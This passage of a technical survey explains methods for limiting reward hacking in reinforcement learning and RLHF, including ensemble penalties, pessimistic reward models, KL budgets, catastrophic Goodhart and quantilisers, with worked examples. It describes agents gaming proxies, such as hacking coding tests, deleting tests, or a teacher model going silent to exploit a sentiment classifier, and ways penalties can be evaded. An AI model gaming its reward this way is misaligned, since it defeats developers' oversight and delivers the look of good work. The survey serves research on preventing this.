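A step that fails the test need not end the run. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the developer then collects more information about the true reward, uses it to get a proxy with a smaller θ, and continues training. In the four-step example, suppose expert judgements reduce θ from 30° to 20° and leave the proxy almost unchanged. The threshold falls to 0.34, so the third step passes and training pauses again before the fourth. The developer therefore collects expensive judgements only when the proxy's remaining error could matter.

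The paper proves that the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the developer can keep reducing θ towards zero and always has a valid bound. It doesn't test the procedure on a realistic task. Expert reviewers can rank outputs, but ranking alone doesn't guarantee a bound on the angle.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have applied the stopping rule itself to a language model. One difficulty is the number of states the occupancy measure has to cover, since the state is everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 fragments each, so no one can list the states or compute the projection directly.

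The alternative is to estimate the distance from samples, but sampling error increases the measured distance. If a developer draws two samples of 1,000 state–action pairs from the same policy, and the policy spreads its visits over a great many pairs, the samples will appear about 0.045 apart, although the true distance is zero. A real training step between two such policies may be smaller than that, in which case the measured gain per unit of distance would be far too low and the rule would stop training for no good reason.

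Laidlaw and colleagues point out that when a model writes one answer per prompt, and the whole answer counts as a single action, the KL divergence between two occupancy measures equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is much easier to estimate. The same equality holds for a family of divergences that includes KL, but not for the straight-line distance in the stopping rule. It also does not hold for agents that act over many steps, where one action changes the states that follow.

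Another Alignment Forum commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models looks anything like steepest ascent through a polytope. Theorem 1 doesn't require this, because it holds for any two policies, however training got from one to the other. An irregular path can therefore make the rule stop too early, but it can't cause an undetected fall. Finding a valid θ and measuring the distance are harder problems.

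The closest extension to language models is a version of the worst-case objective in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Liu, Sun and Zheng train the agent on the worst of all true rewards that have a correlation r with the proxy over the situations the base policy meets. Their objective has the same form as a cos θ − b sin θ, with r in place of cos θ. They measure a and b from the base policy and give more weight to deviations in situations it rarely meets. The result is a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy, and it closely resembles the penalties on occupancy measures that keep an agent near a trusted policy.

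To estimate how far the agent has moved, they train a classifier to distinguish its behaviour from the base policy's. This avoids listing the states, but the estimate is only as accurate as the classifier. When they trained the classifier more thoroughly, agents spent much less time in situations the base policy never reached.

One of their five tests was RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Their method had a better worst-case reward than the alternatives they tried, and a competitive true reward. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method maximises that quantity. The score also excludes any runs in which the agent did something the base policy never does, and they reported the share of such behaviour separately. Their guarantee doesn't cover such behaviour either, including newly invented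 hacks, because a correlation over familiar situations doesn't limit how bad an unfamiliar one can be.

Liu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to set the bound r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which for RLHF was r = 0.4. At that value, each unit of sideways movement has to bring at least 2.3 units of proxy reward to be worthwhile.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that RLHF should not protect only the worst-case absolute reward. It uses *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy gets under a possible true reward and the most that any policy could get under it. In the coding example, stopping at the edge has a regret of 0.75 if the true reward is 2x − y and 0.55 if it is 0.4x + 2.2y. Regret includes the reward lost through excessive caution,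 so using it might reduce losses like those in the cliff worlds. But the developer still has to decide which true rewards are possible.

For a language model today, it is more practical to predict hacking from trial runs, as Deng and colleagues do, or to stop when an alarm like the one in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* goes off. These methods don't need an angle or an occupancy measure, but they give no guarantee, and a forecast based on trial runs can only cover hacks that appeared in those runs.

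## Subtracting a penalty where the reward model is unsure

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and worst-case objective both use a single number for how wrong the proxy could be, whatever the agent is doing. But a reward model's errors vary, and they are largest on outputs unlike its training data. A developer who can tell roughly where the scores are unreliable can subtract a penalty there and leave the reward unchanged elsewhere. The agent then has less incentive to produce outputs whose high scores may be mistakes.

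### Why unfamiliar outputs get the wrong scores

A reward model learns from a fixed set of human judgements about an earlier model's outputs, but optimisation then changes the outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same data disagree about the new outputs. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs (the initial training on a large body of text). On summaries like those in the training data, the smallest models predicted human preferences with 65.8% accuracy on average and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so they looked interchangeable. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced their agreement further.

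Optimisation also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model is right about 999 answers in 1,000 but gives one bad answer the highest score of all. A program that picks the highest scorer from 16 random answers will return the bad one 1.6% of the time, and one that picks from 1,000 will return it 63% of the time. If the model underrates an answer instead, the agent avoids it, which lowers quality somewhat.

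### Three ways to combine an ensemble

A single reward model doesn't indicate how reliable each score is. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same judgements from different random starting points. The models' scores should be close together where the judgements determine what the score should be, and more spread out elsewhere.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

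- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which guards against overrating as long as one model in the ensemble does not overrate the output
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

The table shows the rules applied to three outputs, using λ = 0.5 and the sample variance (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of models).

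| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The agent prefers B to A under the mean, but A to B under the other two rules, because the models disagree about B. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models instead, which gives B 1.67, still below A.) If C's score comes from an error that all three models share, no rule detects it, and C ranks first under every rule.

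The reward models' scores need a common scale before any rule can sensibly combine them. Training on pairs of outputs fixes only the difference between their scores, so one model might score a pair 1 and 2 while another scores it 101 and 102. The minimum would then always come from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training objective that pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

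The main drawback is having to run several models instead of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives the extra memory and computation as a reason to look for ways to estimate uncertainty that use less of both.

### What the early ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model supplies the true reward. Their ensembles had five members, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the training judgements to imitate disagreement among people.

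In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the true reward never started to fall when answers were scored by the ensemble's minimum or with the variance penalty. It did start to fall when they were scored by the ensemble's mean and the labels were noisy. Ensembles ended with a true reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

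Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes many small updates. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

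Eisenstein and colleagues, publishing two months later, were less optimistic. They used human judgements instead of labels from a large model, and they compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five members came from separate pretraining runs. In the other, they shared one pretraining run and differed only in the later training on human judgements. Both ensembles beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained one did better, but neither eliminated reward hacking.

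The remaining hacks were shared errors like output C. Summarisation models wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too wordy when rewarded for summary quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every member of the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not address the user's request.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues nearly eliminated overoptimisation even though their ensembles all shared their pretraining, which is the weaker design in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison. Coste and colleagues' setting was therefore probably easier, with another model standing in for people's preferences. The human data used by Eisenstein and colleagues is closer to what a developer would face.

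This also affects how to build an independent check. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that trained two reward models on separate halves of the human judgements, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure quality. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models were pretrained on the same data, so they probably shared errors, and the gap between their scores may have understated the hacking.

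### How strong the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 was best for best-of-n selection and reported that many other values also worked. Their value does not transfer directly to other reward models because the right λ depends on the scale of the scores. If one ensemble's scores are all twice as large as another's, its means are twice as large but its variances are four times as large, so it needs half the λ for the same effect.

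Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combining rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an output as a probability distribution, which the scores of an ensemble can approximate. An imaginary opponent may replace this distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between the two. After the opponent's best move, the reward that remains is

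−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the possible rewards r. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β).

The next table applies this to output B, with scores of 1, 3 and 5:

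| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Mean − λ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.74 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.54 | −1.0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.01 | −197 |

The two columns are close only when β is large. With λ = 1, the variance penalty lowers B's reward below the lowest score any model gave it, which no weighted average of the three scores could do.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which would leave no λ to tune, though they say the two weights need not be equal. With Coste and colleagues' KL weight of 0.01, this would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n selection. At such small weights, the exact formula would practically equal the lowest of the models' rewards, while the variance penalty would swamp the reward even where the models disagreed only slightly.

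Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. The typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, or about 71% for five. A penalty that should be 2.0 could easily come out as 0.6 or 3.4. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models.

The formula is reliable only if the distribution it starts from is accurate. Standard training data records which output people preferred but not how strongly, so a preference of 51% looks the same as one of 99%. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with a method that uses it. Because their paper is purely theoretical, it explains the existing rules but does not show that its own default works better.

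### Reward models trained to be cautious

An alternative is to build the caution into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then repeat three steps:

1. For a batch of prompts, the base policy writes several answers each, 64 in the main setting, and the current reward model picks its favourite.
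2. A training update lowers the scores of those favourites relative to answers from a reference policy.
3. The same update also holds the reward model to the recorded human preferences, so it can't simply lower every high score.

High scores stay high if the human judgements support them. Unlike an ensemble's penalty, the updates can lower the score of output C, because they don't depend on disagreement between models. They can't correct errors in the judgements themselves. If people in the data preferred longer summaries out of habit, the updates would keep rewarding length.

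Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with policy and reward models of about 1 billion parameters. They measured how often another language model preferred the result to a summary written by a person. In best-of-64 selection, the win rate rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% with the pessimistic one. The results of reinforcement learning were more dramatic:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
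|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while optimising the pessimistic one produced the best policy of the four. So a policy can move a long way from its starting point and still do well. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 points of the best policy, so on this task a developer who already uses a KL penalty would gain little by switching to the pessimistic model. Combining the pessimistic model with a KL penalty lowered the score by 4.8 points.

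Under the accompanying theorem, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the human judgements cover adequately, if the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. There is no guarantee of how it compares with good policies that the data doesn't cover.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the source of the hacking detector described earlier as a stopping signal, tries to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features. Its reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. Training favours lists that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information in them. On familiar test data, InfoRM based on Llama 2 was about as accurate as a standard reward model (73.7% against 73.6% on helpfulness). On RewardBench, a set of unfamiliar comparisons, it scored 68.7% against 64.9%.

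The researchers then trained policies with four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using different reward models, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost against each of the three ensemble rules, for every base model and every set of prompts. With Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, it beat the variance penalty in 48.7% of comparisons and lost in 15.6%. No combining rule seems best in general, since on those prompts the minimum came closest to InfoRM with Llama 2, but the plain mean came closest with Mistral and Qwen2.5.

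InfoRM sometimes did worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5, it won 29.7% and lost 37.8%, and it lost slightly more often than it won with Llama 3. The paper reports that some hacking remained on these prompts.

To deal with that, the researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to the distance between an answer's compressed list and those of the base policy's answers. They did this because answers GPT-4 had labelled as hacks lay far from the base policy's. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with this penalty beat the standard model with a KL penalty for all four base models. GPT-4 both identified the hacks and judged the answers, so neither result would reveal a fault that GPT-4 overlooks.

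### Adding disagreement among people

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among people. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method divides an action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with both:

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

σ_m is the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates, σ_h is the standard deviation across human ratings, and α and β are their weights. The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, which makes the divisor 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If we treat the scores in the earlier example as value estimates and the human raters agree, B falls from 3.0 to 1.0, as it did with the variance penalty. C keeps its score of 5 if the raters agree, but drops to 2.0 if their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so human disagreement can reveal an error that all the models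 share.

The main test was a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which three trap squares gave a reward of 4 and the goal gave 10. An ordinary learning agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average in the final 100 episodes of training. The discount reduced this by 93.6%, to 274. On a smaller grid, the ordinary agent averaged 16.2 visits, and an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement without acting on them averaged 13.5. Discounting for model disagreement alone reduced the average to 4, and discounting for both kinds reduced it to about 0.

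The simulation made the traps easy to detect. Its three raters were programs that added random noise to a reward, and one of them was five times noisier at the traps than elsewhere. Human raters may agree with one another about a hack that looks good.

The agent's caution may also have kept it from doing the task. Walking straight to the goal takes 18 steps and, with 0.1 deducted per step, would score about 8. The discounting agent averaged 1.23, which suggests it rarely reached the goal. Singha attributes the low figure to avoiding the traps, but an agent can avoid them and still reach the goal.

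The opposite policy, a bonus for uncertainty, is common in reinforcement learning because it encourages exploration. Singha compared the discount with one such method, and when the reward contained a planted error, the bonus drew the agent towards that error. Hahami and colleagues' formula also has a version with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises the reward. A developer who reuses an exploration method should therefore check whether it rewards or penalises uncertainty.

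### Small steps where the models agree

The experiments above cover single training runs, so the evidence on drift across versions is indirect. However, an ensemble's penalty depends on the output, not on the steps that led to it, so dividing a large change into small steps does not avoid it. The same holds for InfoRM's distance penalty if the developer measures from the original base policy. Measuring from each new version instead would allow drift, as the per-version limit on KL divergence did in the earlier example.

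But the penalty doesn't limit how many steps the agent can take in a direction where the models agree. Suppose every member of an ensemble adds 0.1 to the score for each extra sentence, useful or not. Thirty updates that each add one sentence raise every score by 3 and leave the variance unchanged. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score all rise with every step, whatever the value of λ. The penalty may even encourage this drift, because it lowers the reward for alternatives the models disagree about.

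### When λ is wrong

A badly chosen λ can allow drift even where the models disagree. Suppose that after an agent moves a distance d, the mean score is d, the variance is 0.25d² and the true reward is d − 0.1d², which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. The agent maximises d − 0.25λd² and stops at d = 2/λ.

| λ | Where the agent stops (d) | Penalised score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
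| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The best value of λ is 0.4. Doubling it loses a quarter of the possible gain, while halving it loses all of it, so it is safer to err towards a large λ. The penalised score is highest for the smallest λ, where the true reward is worst, so it can't be used to choose λ. That choice needs an independent check. If the members of the ensemble share most of their errors and the variance is only half as large, the agent goes twice as far, just as if the developer had halved λ.

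In Singha's experiments, the agent sometimes returned to the traps when λ was below 2, and above 10 it explored less and earned less. That range is specific to the simulation, but the pattern matches the table.

### When the penalty blocks good behaviour

Disagreement does not show which model is right. Output B might be a new and better solution that only one model scores highly, and the penalty would suppress it as it would a hack. This matters most when the developer wants the agent to find methods people haven't thought of, because those outputs are the least like the training data.

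A developer can avoid some of this problem by asking reviewers to judge outputs on which the models disagree. If reviewers find that B deserves a 5, the developer can add their verdict to the training data and retrain the ensemble, which should shrink the penalty on similar outputs. Hahami and colleagues cite recent work that has a stronger model judge uncertain cases, which is cheaper but adds that model's own errors. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the highest-scoring outputs on which the models agree, since outputs like C would otherwise never reach them.

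## Limiting how far the agent moves from a trusted policy

An ensemble's penalty does not limit movement in directions where all the reward models agree. A more general safeguard is to limit how far the agent moves from the base policy in any direction, because developers usually choose a proxy with behaviour like the base policy's in mind. It is difficult to find a measure of distance that catches harmful changes and still permits useful ones.

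### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average proxy reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ base policy),

where β is the price of one nat. The best solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(U/β), where U is the output's proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

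Suppose a coding agent writes either an honest solution or a hack that scores 1 point more, and the base policy hacks once in 1,000 attempts.

| β | Attempts that are hacks | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns an occasional hack into the usual answer. A developer can't work out a safe β in advance, because it depends on how much extra reward the hack earns. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ran into this problem with a constant penalty per token (a word or part of a word). The penalty became negligible once the agent found a strategy with a high enough score. A penalty large enough to prevent that also stopped the agent from learning anything, so they switched to a fixed budget of nats for the whole task.

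### Small allowances over many steps

The KL divergence over a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each action, averaged over the runs that the new policy produces. If the base policy causes some event with probability p, a policy that always causes it must diverge by at least ln(1/p) nats in total. For a one-in-a-million event, this minimum is 13.8 nats. Spread over a run of 10,000 actions, it averages 0.0014 nats per action, which looks like almost no change.

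Even a limit of 0.01 nats per action allows a total of 100 nats over 10,000 actions. That is enough for the agent to guarantee an event that the base policy would cause about once in 10⁴³ runs.

The agent can concentrate its divergence in a few actions. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions, and a hack requires three of them, each with a 1% chance under the base policy. Making all three certain adds 4.6 nats of divergence at each and none at the other 9,997. Neither a cap of 5 nats on any single action nor a cap of 0.002 nats on the average would prevent the hack. Only a small limit on the total is reliable. The table assumes that the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so that Aouad and colleagues' limit of σ√(2K) applies.

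| Total budget (nats) | Largest possible gain in true reward | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4σ | 1% |
| 1.06 | 1.5σ | 10% |
| 6.2 | 3.5σ | 50% |
| 13.8 | 5.3σ | 100% |

The last column is a worst case, in which the agent uses the whole budget on that one event and so can't also achieve the gain in the middle column. Still, a developer who wants to guarantee that the event's probability stays below 1% has to give up most of the benefit of training.

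### When the base policy only predicts a trusted person

These figures assume that the base policy itself is trustworthy. In practice it is a model trained to predict what people write, and a model that predicts a trusted person is less safe than that person. Suppose an engineer never deletes test records, but the model gives deletion a 1% chance. Training minimises the divergence of the engineer from the model, which here is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model will delete records 1% of the time, so its divergence from the model is zero but its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

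Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is severe in situations the model has never met. They study an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program half as much weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted person well.
2. Add instructions to behave the same way until some new event happens, such as the start of the year 2030, and to maximise the reward after that.
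3. Both programs fit the past data equally well, because the event has not happened yet. The longer one therefore keeps a share of the weight that depends only on the length of the added instructions.
4. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the longer program, and the total KL divergence is at most the length of the instructions in bits.

If the instructions took 20 bits, the predictor would give the longer program about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and following it would add about 13.9 nats of divergence from the predictor. Real instructions would be longer, since they have to specify the reward, the event and a way of searching for good actions. But the agent adds this divergence only once, however long it acts afterwards.

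More training data hardly helps, because an event stops being new only once it has happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters only if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous, which the researchers assume. It also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so they tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which played both teacher and student in short conversations. Training rewarded the teacher according to how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The base policy was Mixtral without this training, and the teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for moving away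 from it in each 256-token conversation.

The trained teachers learned to give empty replies. The student then often replied with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing it used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing so that more replies would fit.

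In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 82% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total divergence limits stayed the same, empty messages were as frequent as in shorter conversations under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit, although the average divergence per token was lower.

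Ten nats is not unusual, since the best policy that Xu and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty had moved 9.2 nats. Cohen and colleagues point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and that a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student would plausibly appear in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from real people, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

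The experiment used one model and a reward that measured teaching poorly. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward. The results show that a tight budget can fail, but they don't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious base policy. It keeps a set of predictors that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three predictors give these probabilities for a coding agent's next action:

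| Action | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask a colleague | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Delete the test | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability, 0.2. If the set contains the correct predictor, an agent within a given number of nats of this policy is also within that many nats of the trusted person's policy. The agent asks for help less often as data accumulates. But nobody knows how to compute such a policy for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic.

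Another option is to limit *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. This is worse than limiting KL divergence, because a limit of 1% lets the agent do something with probability 1% that the base policy never does. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules this out, because the divergence would be infinite.

### When a few errors are enormous

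A small KL budget can also fail because a few outputs have huge errors in their scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t as t increases. The paper proves that, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policy gets an average proxy reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the base policy.

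The proof makes outputs with errors above t slightly more common. Suppose the base policy has a 1/t³ chance of an error above t, and the agent raises that chance to 1/t.

| t | Chance under the base policy | Chance for the agent | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1.5 |
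| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.5 |

The KL divergence approaches zero while the gain in proxy reward stays the same. If the agent produced the outputs in the last row ten times as often, the average proxy reward would rise by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.17.

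Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such policies earn no more true reward on average than the base policy. The outcome could be worse if harms are heavy-tailed too, because the same theorem, applied to harm instead of score, implies that a tiny KL divergence doesn't limit expected damage.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an agent under an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to move further from the base policy and gain some true reward. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is high, an agent at its cap gains more proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme than by improving its other answers, so they expect quality to fall back towards the base policy's.

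They found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. If 1% of answers had been the best text they found, the KL divergence from the trusted policy would have been 13.35 nats and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. They could not rule out worse texts, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

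Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if errors are neither heavy-tailed nor related to the true reward, and there is no ceiling on how good an answer can be. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, scores are correct on average at every level of quality, but the scores vary only for middling answers, so selecting ever higher scores eventually favours middling answers again.

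A bounded reward, such as 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, can't have heavy tails, so it rules out this failure. But it can cause a different one when real outcomes are extreme. If a trading agent's reward reaches its floor at a loss of a thousand pounds, the agent has no incentive to avoid losing a billion.

### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

A limit on the probability of each action gives stronger protection against rare events than a limit on the average divergence. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's paper proposing the *quantiliser*, which uses such a limit. She was concerned with agents whose goals leave something out, such as one told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

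A quantiliser ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to how often the base policy takes each one. With q = 1, it copies the base policy. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the base policy might take.

The proof of its guarantee is short. Write D(a) for the base policy's probability of action a. The quantiliser's probability of a is either 0 or D(a)/q, except at the cut-off, where it may be lower. So it is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be anything from zero upwards. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives

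expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 choices, doing 1,000 units of harm, so its expected harm per choice is 0.1. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser takes that action at most once in 1,000 choices, so its expected harm is at most 1. An agent that maximised the proxy might take the action every time, for an expected harm of 1,000. The developer only needs to know that the base policy rarely causes the harm.

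A quantiliser with q = 0.1 moves ln 10 = 2.3 nats from the base policy. A KL budget of the same size would let an agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 20%, while the quantiliser can raise it to at most one in 100,000. But if the proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the quantiliser raises the average score by only 1.75σ, compared with up to 2.15σ under the KL budget.

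Developers can get a similar guarantee from best-of-n selection, which means sampling n actions and taking the best. According to the discussion page *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is simpler and almost as good. The chance that any particular action is among the n samples is at most n times its probability under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most n times the base policy's. If training has changed the policy being sampled, the bound is relative to that changed policy, not the original.

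*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. The guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. If the proxy also leaves out benefits, these can cancel out the harms, so the average error under the base policy can be small even when the harms are large. Omitted benefits of up to c lower the guaranteed result by c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c at q = 0.1. If there is no limit on either omitted harms or omitted benefits, only an exact copy of the base policy has any guarantee.

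Carey then compared quantilisers with copies of human behaviour and with agents that maximised the proxy, in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel far, but the proxy was how far it leaned forward, so the maximising agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they got more true reward than the maximising agent in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee held. The evidence supports quantilisers as protection against a flawed proxy, but much less as a way to improve on the people they copy.

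### Many choices in a row

The bound weakens quickly when a quantiliser makes a series of choices. At q = 0.1, each choice can become up to ten times as likely as under the base policy, so a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely. A multi-step hack that the base policy would carry out once in ten billion runs could happen every time, even if each choice is among the top 10%.

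This happens only when the harm depends on the combination of choices. If each choice does its own separate harm, the harms add up to at most ten times the base policy's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilisers to long tasks, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. The assumption fails for reward hacking through small steps.

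The developer can restore the factor of ten by sampling whole plans. The base policy writes complete ten-step plans, and the quantiliser picks at random from the top 10% of them. Another option is to keep separate choices but make each one less selective. Picking from the top 79% each time also gives a total factor of ten, because 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. If each choice adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy with standard deviation 1, the gains are as follows:

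| Method | Average gain in proxy reward | Largest increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at each of ten choices | 17.5 | 10,000,000,000 times |
| Top 10% of whole plans | 5.5 | 10 times |
| Top 79% at each of ten choices | 3.6 | 10 times |

Whole plans keep about a third of the gain, and the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so they would keep a tenth for a task with 100 steps. The agent must also be able to try out or simulate complete plans before committing to one, which is easy for writing code in a test environment but not for emailing customers.

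*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds further objections. Somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and choose how selective the quantiliser should be. Making the quantiliser more selective seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until it fails, possibly without warning. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to make the agents it builds, or new versions of itself, quantilise.

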